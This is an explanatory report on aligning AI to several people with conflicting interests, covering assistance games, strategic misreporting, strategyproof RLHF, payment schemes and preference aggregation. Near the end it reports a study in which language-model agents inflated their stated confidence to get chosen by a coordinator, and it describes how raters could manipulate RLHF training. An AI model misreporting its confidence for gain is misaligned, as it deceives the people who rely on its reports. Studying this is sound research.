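# Why aligning AI to many people may be harder than aligning it to one: conflicting interests, bargaining and defection

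## What changes when an AI has to serve many people instead of one?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. Researchers usually study how to make an AI that acts for one person pursue that person's goal and not a distorted version of it. A *principal* is a person or organisation whose goals an AI should serve. *Single-principal alignment* means getting an AI to do what one principal wants, and *multi-principal alignment* means getting one or more AIs to serve several principals whose goals conflict.

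When the people an AI serves have conflicting interests, they may misstate what they want, refuse a compromise, or accept one and then break it. A better learning algorithm does not remove their motives for doing so. Some writers conclude that cooperation among people is the harder part of the problem. Judging that claim takes a little game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A useful starting point is the case of a single person, where game theory gives a fairly encouraging answer.

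### One person, one AI

Even one person can be hard to serve, because people specify their goals badly. A designer who rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt may get a robot that dumps the dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes that example from a textbook and proposes that the robot start out uncertain about what the person wants and learn it by interacting with them. The paper models this as a two-player game, which researchers now often call an *assistance game*.

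A hidden parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round, both players see the state of the world $s$, both act, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Then the world moves to its next state. Each player wants to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Because they share a reward function, the human does best when the robot understands $\theta$, and the human has no motive to mislead the robot.

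In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts by treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if the person made two paperclips, the robot would infer a strong preference for them and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each, the robot would infer that they were nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each to show their preference more clearly, the person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

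A person can try to be clear and still be misunderstood. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, includes a related set-up in which the human's choices work as a code. The pair can learn as well as possible if the robot reads the code the way the human writes it, and arbitrarily badly if it does not. The assistance game also assumes that the robot pursues the human's reward, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are still trying to secure. It therefore leaves much of single-principal alignment unsolved, though researchers still build on it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, also starts with a human who knows the objective and a robot that does not.

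The assistance game leaves out any conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that misalignment in the game comes entirely from what the robot does not know. By contrast, in the principal–agent problem, which economists have long studied, an employer tries to get good work out of an employee with desires of their own.

### A second person

Suppose the robot now stocks a cupboard that two colleagues, Ann and Ben, share. Ann's $\theta$ is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.1, so she mildly prefers paperclips and he strongly prefers staples. The robot asks each for their $\theta$ and makes whatever gives the largest total reward according to their answers. If both are honest, it makes 90 staples, worth 36 to Ann and 81 to Ben. If Ann says 1 instead of 0.6, the average answer rises from 0.35 to 0.55 and the robot makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples, worth 50 to each person. Ann gains 14,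 Ben loses 31, and the total falls from 117 to 100.

The robot maximised a combination of two people's interests, as its designers intended, but one of the two people pursued her own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which extends the model to several humans, describes the result as "no longer fully cooperative". The conflict that economists find between employer and employee now arises between the employers, the people the robot serves.

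Ann's lie is also stable. Ben could exaggerate in return, but the lowest number he can give is 0, which brings the average down to 0.5, and the robot still makes 50 of each. Ann has no better lie available either. This is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, give the general condition. If $U_i$ is what party $i$ gets, $\pi_i$ is its policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else, then $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium when

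$$U_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every party $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i$. The survey separates this game-theoretic treatment from a simpler one, in which a designer picks a formula for combining everyone's utilities and optimises the result. In the cupboard the formula was a plain sum, and it went wrong because Ann could choose what to feed into it.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. All three batches the robot could make are Pareto-optimal. Switching from the mixed batch to 90 staples, for example, would help Ben a great deal, but Ann would lose 14. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out wasteful outcomes but doesn't determine whose preferences should prevail.

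### Four cases of delegation

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order. In *single/single* delegation, one person hands a task to one AI, as when Ann has an assistant draft her emails. In *single/multi* delegation, one person uses several AIs. For example, a shopkeeper might use one system to set prices and another to order stock, then run out of stock because the pricing system ran a sale that the ordering system did not account for.

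*Multi/single* means that several people share one AI. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) imagined a household robot working for two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and asked whose preferences it should follow. *Multi/multi* means that several people use several AIs, such as drivers whose navigation apps all send them down the same side street. Critch and Krueger's own cautionary example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading algorithms working for competing parties.

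Critch and Krueger count a company or a ministry as one human if it is united and organised enough for an AI to treat it as one, but they leave open when that holds. They also doubt that a powerful AI would serve a single principal for long. Outsiders would want a share of the control. Its creators might discover that they disagree about what to do with it, especially if they had never been confident of succeeding. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups would have reasons to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the *multiplicity thesis*. It is an argument from incentives, and people might still cope well with having many principals and many AIs.

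### When separate AIs meet

Multi/multi delegation can go wrong even if nobody lies and every AI does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an assistant that books appointments at the same busy clinic. An assistant can book the one slot its owner needs, or it can grab several and cancel the spares at the last minute. The payoffs below are invented. Ann's comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

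| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben's assistant books one | Ben's assistant hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant books one | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann's assistant hoards | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets one more point if her assistant hoards, whatever Ben's assistant does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if his shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if his hoards. The same is true for Ben, so both assistants hoard and each owner gets 1 when both could have had 3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Defection* means taking the individually profitable action that harms the group, which here is hoarding. Mutual hoarding is the only Nash equilibrium in the table and the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

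Now suppose Ann and Ben are friends, and each would feel bad about crowding out the other when the other shows restraint. The value of hoarding in that case falls from 4 to 2.

| Assurance game | Ben's assistant books one | Ben's assistant hoards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant books one | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ann's assistant hoards | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann does better when her assistant does the same as Ben's, whether that means booking one slot or hoarding. This is an *assurance game* (or stag hunt), in which each party wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both assistants book one slot and one in which both hoard. With these payoffs, Ann should have her assistant book one slot if she thinks Ben's is more likely than not to do the same.

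Friends in an assurance game need a reason to trust each other, and a believable promise may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help, because Ann does best by hoarding even if she trusts Ben completely. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of dealing with Ben again. Whether rival AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game therefore matters a good deal for policy.

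Conflict can arise at three points. People who share an AI have to tell it their preferences, and may distort them, as Ann did. They also have to agree on its goals and then keep the agreement. Somebody chose to add up Ann's and Ben's rewards, and Ann might have held out for a different rule. Finally, people with separate AIs can compete through them, much as rival developers compete to build them.

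### People with no say

Another patient at the clinic who never gets a slot because two assistants hoarded them all is a *stakeholder*, meaning anyone whom an AI's behaviour affects, whether or not they have a say in its goals. Stakeholders usually include the AI's principals, along with many other people.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from others in much the same way. Principals are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should also give weight to the interests of others, such as third parties in a conversation, but it does not act for them. The main principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products, so even a chat with one person can involve three parties with different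 aims. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar parties for AI agents in general and treats whose interests take precedence as partly a governance choice.

In another of Miller's examples, an AI gives tactical advice to an army platoon. The Pentagon bought it to pursue its own idea of victory, but the lieutenant and sergeants are the ones who interact with it, and they have careers and families to think about. The ordinary soldiers have their own agendas, and the few thousand civilians who live on the battlefield may not have been consulted.

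In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses "principal" more widely, to include both the people a system affects and those who make, run or profit from it, and argues that an AI is only ever aligned relative to some of them. The main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. It learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have patrolled more than where crimes occurred, so neighbourhoods with a history of heavy policing look risky and draw still more patrols. Such software could suit the police department that bought it and still harm the residents, who have the least access to any means of correcting it.

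This also limits what cooperation among principals can achieve. Ann and Ben might agree to split the clinic's slots between themselves and leave none for anyone else. Their deal could be Pareto-optimal if we count only Ann and Ben.

### What "harder" could mean

Miller concluded that aligning an AI with "humans in general" will be very hard because humans are not aligned with each other. This report tests the stronger claim that cooperation among people is harder than aligning an AI to one person. People who argue about that claim are often comparing different things.

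Some people who say that aligning AI to many people is harder mean that it is harder in theory. A method that serves any number of people must also serve one, so the general problem cannot be easier than the single-principal case. This follows almost from logic alone and settles little. It is more useful to compare single-principal alignment with the problem that remains once it is solved and each person can have a faithful AI. LaCroix expects difficulty to grow as a system's stakeholders become more diverse, though he offers this as a structural claim and not as a theorem. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had few direct stakeholders. But AlphaFold also had a goal that its makers could write down precisely, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the number of stakeholders.

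The answer also depends on how much we ask of the AI. LaCroix argues that no set of values specific enough to steer an AI would suit all of humanity. A reader replying to Miller asked only for improvements that would please almost everyone, such as saving someone dying of cancer. Miller doubted that people would agree even on this, because many regard mortality as natural and good, and governments have not agreed to spend much on longevity research.

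Aligning AI to many people may also be harder in the sense that a solution is less likely to arrive in time. A problem that is easy to solve in theory can stay unsolved because nobody has a strong enough reason to act. In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Critch said existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of competition among many AIs and the parties behind them, where commercial incentives do not naturally take care of safety. This is a forecast about markets and institutions, so an impossibility theorem would neither confirm nor refute it.

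Others mean that the problem is more neglected. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored research fields out of ten for neglect, though he called the scores entirely subjective. For 2020, he gave 1 to preference learning, which he classed as single/single. He gave 5 to computational social choice, the study of procedures for group decisions, and 7 to work on holding machine-learning systems and their makers accountable, a multi/multi field. But he gave 6 to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which he also classed as single/single. So even by his own scoring, neglect did not rise steadily with the number of people. A high score also doesn't show that a problem is difficult, since researchers can neglect easy problems too.

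## Will people tell a shared AI what they really want?

Three colleagues share an AI assistant that comments on their drafts, and they have to agree on how blunt it should be, from 0 (very gentle) to 1 (brutal). Dan wants 0.2, Eva wants 0.4 and Finn wants 0.9. Each is happier the closer the setting is to their own ideal.

If the assistant averages their answers and all three are honest, it settles on 0.5. But Finn would like a higher number and the other two a lower one, so they all have a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose Finn says 1 and Dan says 0. Eva can then bring the average to 0.4, her ideal, by saying 0.2. These reports are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer, since Dan and Finn are already at the ends of the scale and Eva has the result she wants. All three reports the assistant receives are false.

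Now suppose the assistant takes the median, the middle answer, instead. With honest answers that is 0.4. Finn gains nothing by saying 1, because the middle answer is still Eva's. He can move the median only by going below 0.4, which makes it worse for him. Dan is in the same position from the other side, and Eva already has what she wants. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, whatever the others say. The median is strategyproof here and the average is not. (Both gave 0.4 in the end, but only by luck. If Eva wanted 0.25, the median would be 0.25, while Dan and Eva would both say 0 to an averaging assistant and end up with a third.)

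The median works because everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes a setting less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Many choices about an AI's behaviour don't fit this pattern. An assistant asked a medical question, for example, could answer in full, give a cautious half-answer or refuse. One person might like the half-answer best and a refusal least. Another might like a full answer best and the half-answer least, because they think it misleads. A third might like a refusal best and a full answer least. However the three options are ordered, the middle one is somebody's last choice, so that person's preferences are not single-peaked and the assistant can't rely on picking the median.

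### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule cannot solve the problem in general, as Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. Their result covers rules that ask everyone to rank the options and then pick a winner without using chance. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's first choice always wins.

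Adding a third option to a vote can give people a reason to misreport what they want. In a group of nine, four people put A first, three put B first, and two put C first and B second. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If C's two supporters vote for B instead, B wins, which they prefer to A. With only A and B on the ballot, they would have no reason to misreport, because majority voting between two options is strategyproof.

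The proof assumes that nobody can gain by lying about their ranking. Suppose one person changes their ranking and the winner moves from A to B. That person must have preferred A to B before the change, or they could have gained by submitting the new ranking as a lie. By the same reasoning, they must prefer B to A afterwards. So the winner can move from A to B only if the person has swapped the order of those two. Now let everyone rank A first and B last, so that A wins, and then move B to the top of one person's ranking after another. By the end B wins, so somebody's swap must have tipped the result. With only two options, the person who tips the result can differ from case to case. A third option adds the same requirement for two more pairs, and working through the possible rankings shows that the requirements can all hold only if the same person decides every time.

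Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. As Fickinger and colleagues state it, any strategyproof rule must be a lottery over *duple* procedures, which can produce only two outcomes, and *unilateral* procedures, which let one person choose from a fixed set. For example, a group could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, or draw one person's name and let that person decide. Nobody has a reason to lie in either case, but both procedures ignore most of what people say.

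Both theorems show that under any rule outside these narrow families, somebody can gain by lying in some situation. They don't show that people will lie, or that their lies would do much damage. Both also assume that people may have any preferences at all and that no money changes hands, and most attempts to get around the theorems drop one of those assumptions.

### The vote hidden in RLHF

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train a language model, though they seldom describe it as a vote. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of output the raters prefer. This usually involves a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices. The developer pools all the comparisons as if one person had made them.

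When raters disagree, pooling their preferences amounts to a voting rule. In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that this rule is the Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, points out that designers end up with this rule even when they meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

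The Borda count is easy to exploit. Suppose three raters compare every pair of four answers, W, X, Y and Z. Two of them honestly rank the answers X, Y, Z, W and the third ranks them Y, X, Z, W. X scores 8 points and Y scores 7, so X wins. If the third rater instead falsely claims that Z and W are both better than X, X drops to 6 points and Y wins with 7. The rater has to lie in only two comparisons, and each lie looks like an ordinary difference of taste.

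In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out how bad such manipulation can get. In their model, each of $k$ raters has a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of an output. Each rater labels $n$ pairs of outputs, and the AI should maximise the raters' average reward. A strategic rater labels the pairs as someone with different weights would, to pull the final model towards their own preferences.

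They showed that raters can manipulate two recent methods designed for people who disagree. One method maximises a cautious estimate of average reward, and a single strategic rater can bring the average reward down from near its maximum to almost nothing. In their proof, one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that nobody actually cares about. No one else has a view on that feature, so nothing offsets the false preference, and the policy follows it.

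### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method does $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of raters, and that more data doesn't help. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one rater, the dictator, or choose between at most two fixed answers. For example, a dictator among 100 raters might get a reward of 1 from answer A and 0.99 from answer B, while the other 99 get nothing from A and 1 from B. The rule then picks A, for an average reward of 0.01, when B would have given almost 1. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers does just as badly if both are worthless to everyone.

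Real raters are rarely so lopsided, and we can't draw conclusions about a typical group from this result. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, that does much better under some extra assumptions. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.) The method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters, which gives a range of possible medians because the estimates are uncertain. It scores each policy by its worst possible result in that range and picks the policy with the best score.

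The median does the same job as it did for Dan, Eva and Finn: a rater who is already above the middle gains nothing by claiming to be further above it. But errors in the estimates can shift the median and reopen a small opportunity to lie. If there are $d$ features, the most that rater $i$ can gain is of the order of $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\kappa_i$ is larger the less well the rater's examples cover the things the AI might end up doing. The shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

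$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

when the examples cover the best policy well. Both terms shrink to nothing with enough raters and enough labels from each, but the second one grows with the number of raters. With 1,000 raters, it falls below 1 only if each labels more than a million pairs for every feature, leaving constants aside. The method may do better in practice than this worst-case bound.

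The result also assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently, which it can't if, say, politer answers are always longer. The first term depends on the median rater being close to the average one. When a few people care intensely about something and most are indifferent, the median doesn't reflect how much those few care.

### Impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which ways of combining people's preferences are strategyproof, setting aside how to estimate those preferences. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of features. Their main idea is to describe a model by its effects on people instead of by its parameters.

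Suppose the model faces a stream of queries, each a choice between two options. For a query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two options' features. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The model's *impact* is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

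which is how far, on average, it shifts each feature of the outcome compared with tossing a coin. If person $n$ has preference weights $\theta_n$, their welfare is simply $\theta_n^\top\psi$. For example, a model might raise the length of answers by 0.3 and lower their bluntness by 0.1. Someone who puts a weight of 2 on length and 1 on bluntness gets $2 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ from it. The set of all impacts that some model could achieve, or at least come arbitrarily close to, is the *impact space*. It is convex, meaning that any blend of two impacts in it is also in it. Choosing a model for a group then means choosing a point in this set, and economists have studied problems of that form for decades.

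One of their results, adapted from earlier work in economics, describes every strategyproof rule as a set of menus. Each person faces a menu of outcomes that depends only on what the others reported, and the rule gives them their favourite item on it. In the blunt assistant example, if Dan and Eva report 0.2 and 0.4, Finn's report can move the median anywhere between those numbers. That range is his menu, and the median rule gives him 0.4, the item closest to his ideal of 0.9. Under averaging, his menu runs from 0.2 to 0.53. Reporting honestly would get him only 0.5, so he lies to get 0.53.

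Wojtowicz and colleagues found a family of usable rules, which the menu result does not produce by itself. The AI settles each query by a vote in which people report only which of the two options they prefer, and more support for an option never makes it less likely to win. People cannot exaggerate because a vote does not record how strongly they prefer an option. Because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and an honest vote is best for them on each one, honest voting is also best for them overall. These rules are consistent with Gibbard's theorems because each vote is between two options, and because weighted sums of features are a much narrower class of preferences than all possible rankings.

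In a *random dictatorship*, which belongs to this family, the AI picks a person at random for each query and does what that person would want. The designer sets each person's chance of selection in advance, though how to choose these weights is disputed. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes, so the designer doesn't have to build a separate model for each person.

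The drawback is that votes don't show how much people care. If a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the majority usually gets its way and the small group loses a lot. In the worst case, a random dictatorship can therefore deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable total welfare. To test it on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices: which patient should get a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, which of two chatbot responses is better, and whom a self-driving car should spare (the trolley problems of the Moral Machine project). The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a query. A margin of 0.66 means people split about 83 to 17.

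| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A strategyproof rule lost little welfare where people mostly agreed and a lot where they did not. None of the losses comes close to the theoretical worst case, but a quarter of the achievable welfare on chatbot responses is a lot to give up for honest reporting. Some of the numbers are also uncertain. The food data came from 19 people, and for the trolley problems the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of the choices held back for testing, when guessing would get 50%.

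The same mathematics makes RLHF look less alarming than the Borda example does. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that pooled training has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each query and copying their choice. A rater who is torn 60 to 40 between two kinds of answer can therefore gain influence by always picking the kind they favor. This always helps that rater, whatever the other raters do. But if all the raters exaggerate as much as they can, RLHF turns into a vote on each query, and no further lie helps anyone. If the raters have equal weights, it becomes the random dictatorship in the table.

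This holds only if the training queries resemble those the model receives in use, and if the model still chooses between pairs of answers. In the Borda example, only the winning answer mattered, so the third rater could claim that W was better than X without ever having to see W chosen over X.

### When lying costs something

A rater who picks the worse of two answers loses nothing by it. Fickinger and colleagues asked what happens when people instead reveal their preferences through work that matters to them. In their set-up, several people first do a task for themselves while a robot watches, and the robot then acts to maximise their total reward. Each person cares about what the robot does and, with weight $\beta$, about the result of their own work.

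In the simplest version, rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. Acting against your own preferences loses you at least one point on your own work, which counts $\beta$ times, and influencing the robot can gain you at most $M$. So if $\beta$ is greater than $M$, you never gain by lying, whatever rule the robot uses to combine what it saw. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements *collegial*. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to them because it covers people who care only about the final outcome, not about what they did to influence it. Smaller values of $\beta$ also reduce the incentive to lie. With three voters, three options and a simple plurality vote, a third of possible preferences give a voter reason to be strategic when $\beta = 0$, but only a ninth do when $\beta = 1$.

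This idea suits weak AIs better than powerful ones. In a simulated grid world, one strategic person became honest only when $\beta$, the weight of their own work relative to the robot's, was above about 100. A useful AI is likely to contribute far more than the person does. In the paperclip example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person made two items and the robot made 90 or more.

Payments are another way to discourage lying. Economists' standard tool is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. When Ann overstated her taste for paperclips, she gained 14 and Ben lost 31. VCG would charge her 31, leaving her 17 worse off than if she had told the truth.

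The standard VCG mechanism needs people to put a number on every outcome, which few can do. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, instead calculate the payments from pairwise choices, much like those raters make in RLHF. The most anyone can gain by lying then shrinks with the square root of the number of questions each person answers, so halving it takes four times as many questions. They tried the method in a case study of households paid to shift their electricity use. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies related payments to groups that each submit a reward model for a shared language model.

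Charging people for their views on how an AI should discuss abortion is much harder than getting households to put a price on doing the laundry at night. Fickinger and colleagues add that willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much people care when some are richer than others. If the raters are a chatbot's anonymous users, the developer also has little control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) rules out contracts, performance tests and trick questions with known answers for such users, and tries to filter and weight their comparisons instead.

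A developer can pay raters to be honest, but has no correct answer to check their opinions against. *Peer prediction* instead pays each rater according to how well their reports match other people's. If you think answer A is better, that is some evidence that others will too, so saying A is your best choice as long as the others are honest. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proposes paying raters by how closely their ranking agrees with that of a randomly chosen peer. Under several standard models of how rankings vary, honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given level of pay. This is a stronger guarantee than the highest average pay, and it matters if, for instance, raters get a bonus for passing a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) had found that no existing scheme offered this guarantee without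 strong assumptions.

The usual proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about what others are likely to say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for it. Raters may also not try. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a scheme meant to reward effort as well as honesty, though they had not yet proved that it works.

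Peer prediction, however, is poorly suited to conflicting interests. It assumes that raters want to be paid, but a rater who wants to change the model may gladly give up the bonus. Some of the models behind it, including one that Yu uses, also assume that people's rankings are noisy versions of a common ranking. If a minority wants something different, its members might earn more by copying the majority.

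### Would a rater bother?

All of this applies only if a rater has a motive to manipulate the result and enough influence to make it worthwhile. In a large pool, one person has very little influence. The chatbot data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used came from 2,387 people, so with equal weights each would control about 0.04% of the result, and could gain only part of that by lying instead of answering honestly. Someone paid by the task to compare answers for a model they may never use also has little motive to manipulate it.

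Raters have more influence when only a few of them rate a given topic, or when many act together. Influence is greatest when a handful of principals share an AI, as in a family, a company board or a group of governments. These parties also often know roughly what the others want. Misreporting therefore looks more dangerous there than in a crowd of paid raters, and private information about what each party really wants can also get in the way of bargaining.

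People need less knowledge to mislead a shared AI than it seems. Eva had to know what Dan and Finn would say before she could pick 0.2, but Finn could say 1 without knowing anything about the others. Exaggerating in RLHF is just as simple. Fickinger and colleagues showed that, for a robot that learns by imitating people's average behaviour, a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration once it has the others' demonstrations.

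People have manipulated learning systems before. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the senders.

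*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives other examples. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, have lied about their background or experience to get better-paid work. Weather forecasters have overstated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan see as an attempt to gain influence. Hao and Duan propose giving more weight to people whose past reports proved accurate. That works for traffic reports, which a platform can later check against road sensors, but a platform has no similar way to check someone's report that an answer was too blunt.

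None of these cases involves a paid rater who lied in comparisons to change a language model's values. For ordinary RLHF, carelessness may well be a bigger problem than lying. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy and ideology among the reasons raters' labels can mislead. In the kidney data, people gave a different answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same question again, even though they had nothing to gain by changing it.

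A strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honesty either. In laboratory experiments, people often misstate their preferences even when the truth is their best choice, because they don't understand the rule or don't trust it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews that evidence and then tests AI agents in the same position. Agents built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted for job seekers, students or parents, and submitted rankings of employers or schools to a central matching system. In the two systems that allowed a comparison with human subjects, the agents reported truthfully much more often. But their honesty did not follow the theory closely, since one system where lying never helps did not always get more truthful reports than another where it sometimes does.

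AI agents are less honest when they have something to gain and the prompt makes that plain. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of six agents that each propose an answer and state their confidence in it. A coordinator then uses only the two most confident proposals. The researchers fixed each agent's proposal, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents benefited from being chosen, they reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the request was neutral. Of the agents for whom this could change whether they were chosen, 95.8% moved above the cutoff for selection.

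A *proper scoring rule* is the obvious remedy, because it penalises inaccurate confidence so that agents get their best expected score by being honest. It cut the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny for a small exaggeration, while an agent gets the full benefit of being chosen as soon as it crosses the cutoff. If exaggerating by $d$ gets an agent over the cutoff, the agent gains whenever $b > \eta d^2$, where $b$ is the benefit of being chosen and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 0.04$, the agent gains from any such exaggeration smaller than 0.2.

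Zhou and colleagues had more success when they also cancelled the benefit of being chosen. They gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, then let them choose what to report. Under the scoring rule alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 2.1% and 0.8% under two schemes that removed the benefit. One of these schemes also charged each agent for the harm it did to the others, as in VCG. Because the experimenters described the payoffs to the agents, the results show what agents do when given a reason to exaggerate, not how often they would exaggerate unprompted. Cancelling the benefit also requires the platform to know exactly what being chosen is worth to each agent. A platform can know this when it provides the benefit itself, but not when an agent works for an outsider who wants a particular result.

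## Can people agree on whose values an AI should follow?

Suppose the robot that stocks Ann and Ben's cupboard could read their minds. It would find that Ann values a paperclip at 0.6 and a staple at 0.4, while Ben values them at 0.1 and 0.9. Neither could gain by lying, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what the robot's goal must look like if it meets three conditions. The first is that each person has a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, and prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The second is that the robot also chooses between gambles by expected utility. The third is that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the robot is indifferent too. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

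$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x) + c,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $w_i$ is their weight and $c$ is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. If the robot must also favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, all the weights are positive.

The third condition means that the robot's ranking can depend only on how much expected utility each person gets. Tossing a coin between two outcomes gives everyone the average of their two utilities, and by the second condition it must give the robot the average of its own two. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like that. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied sound ones.)

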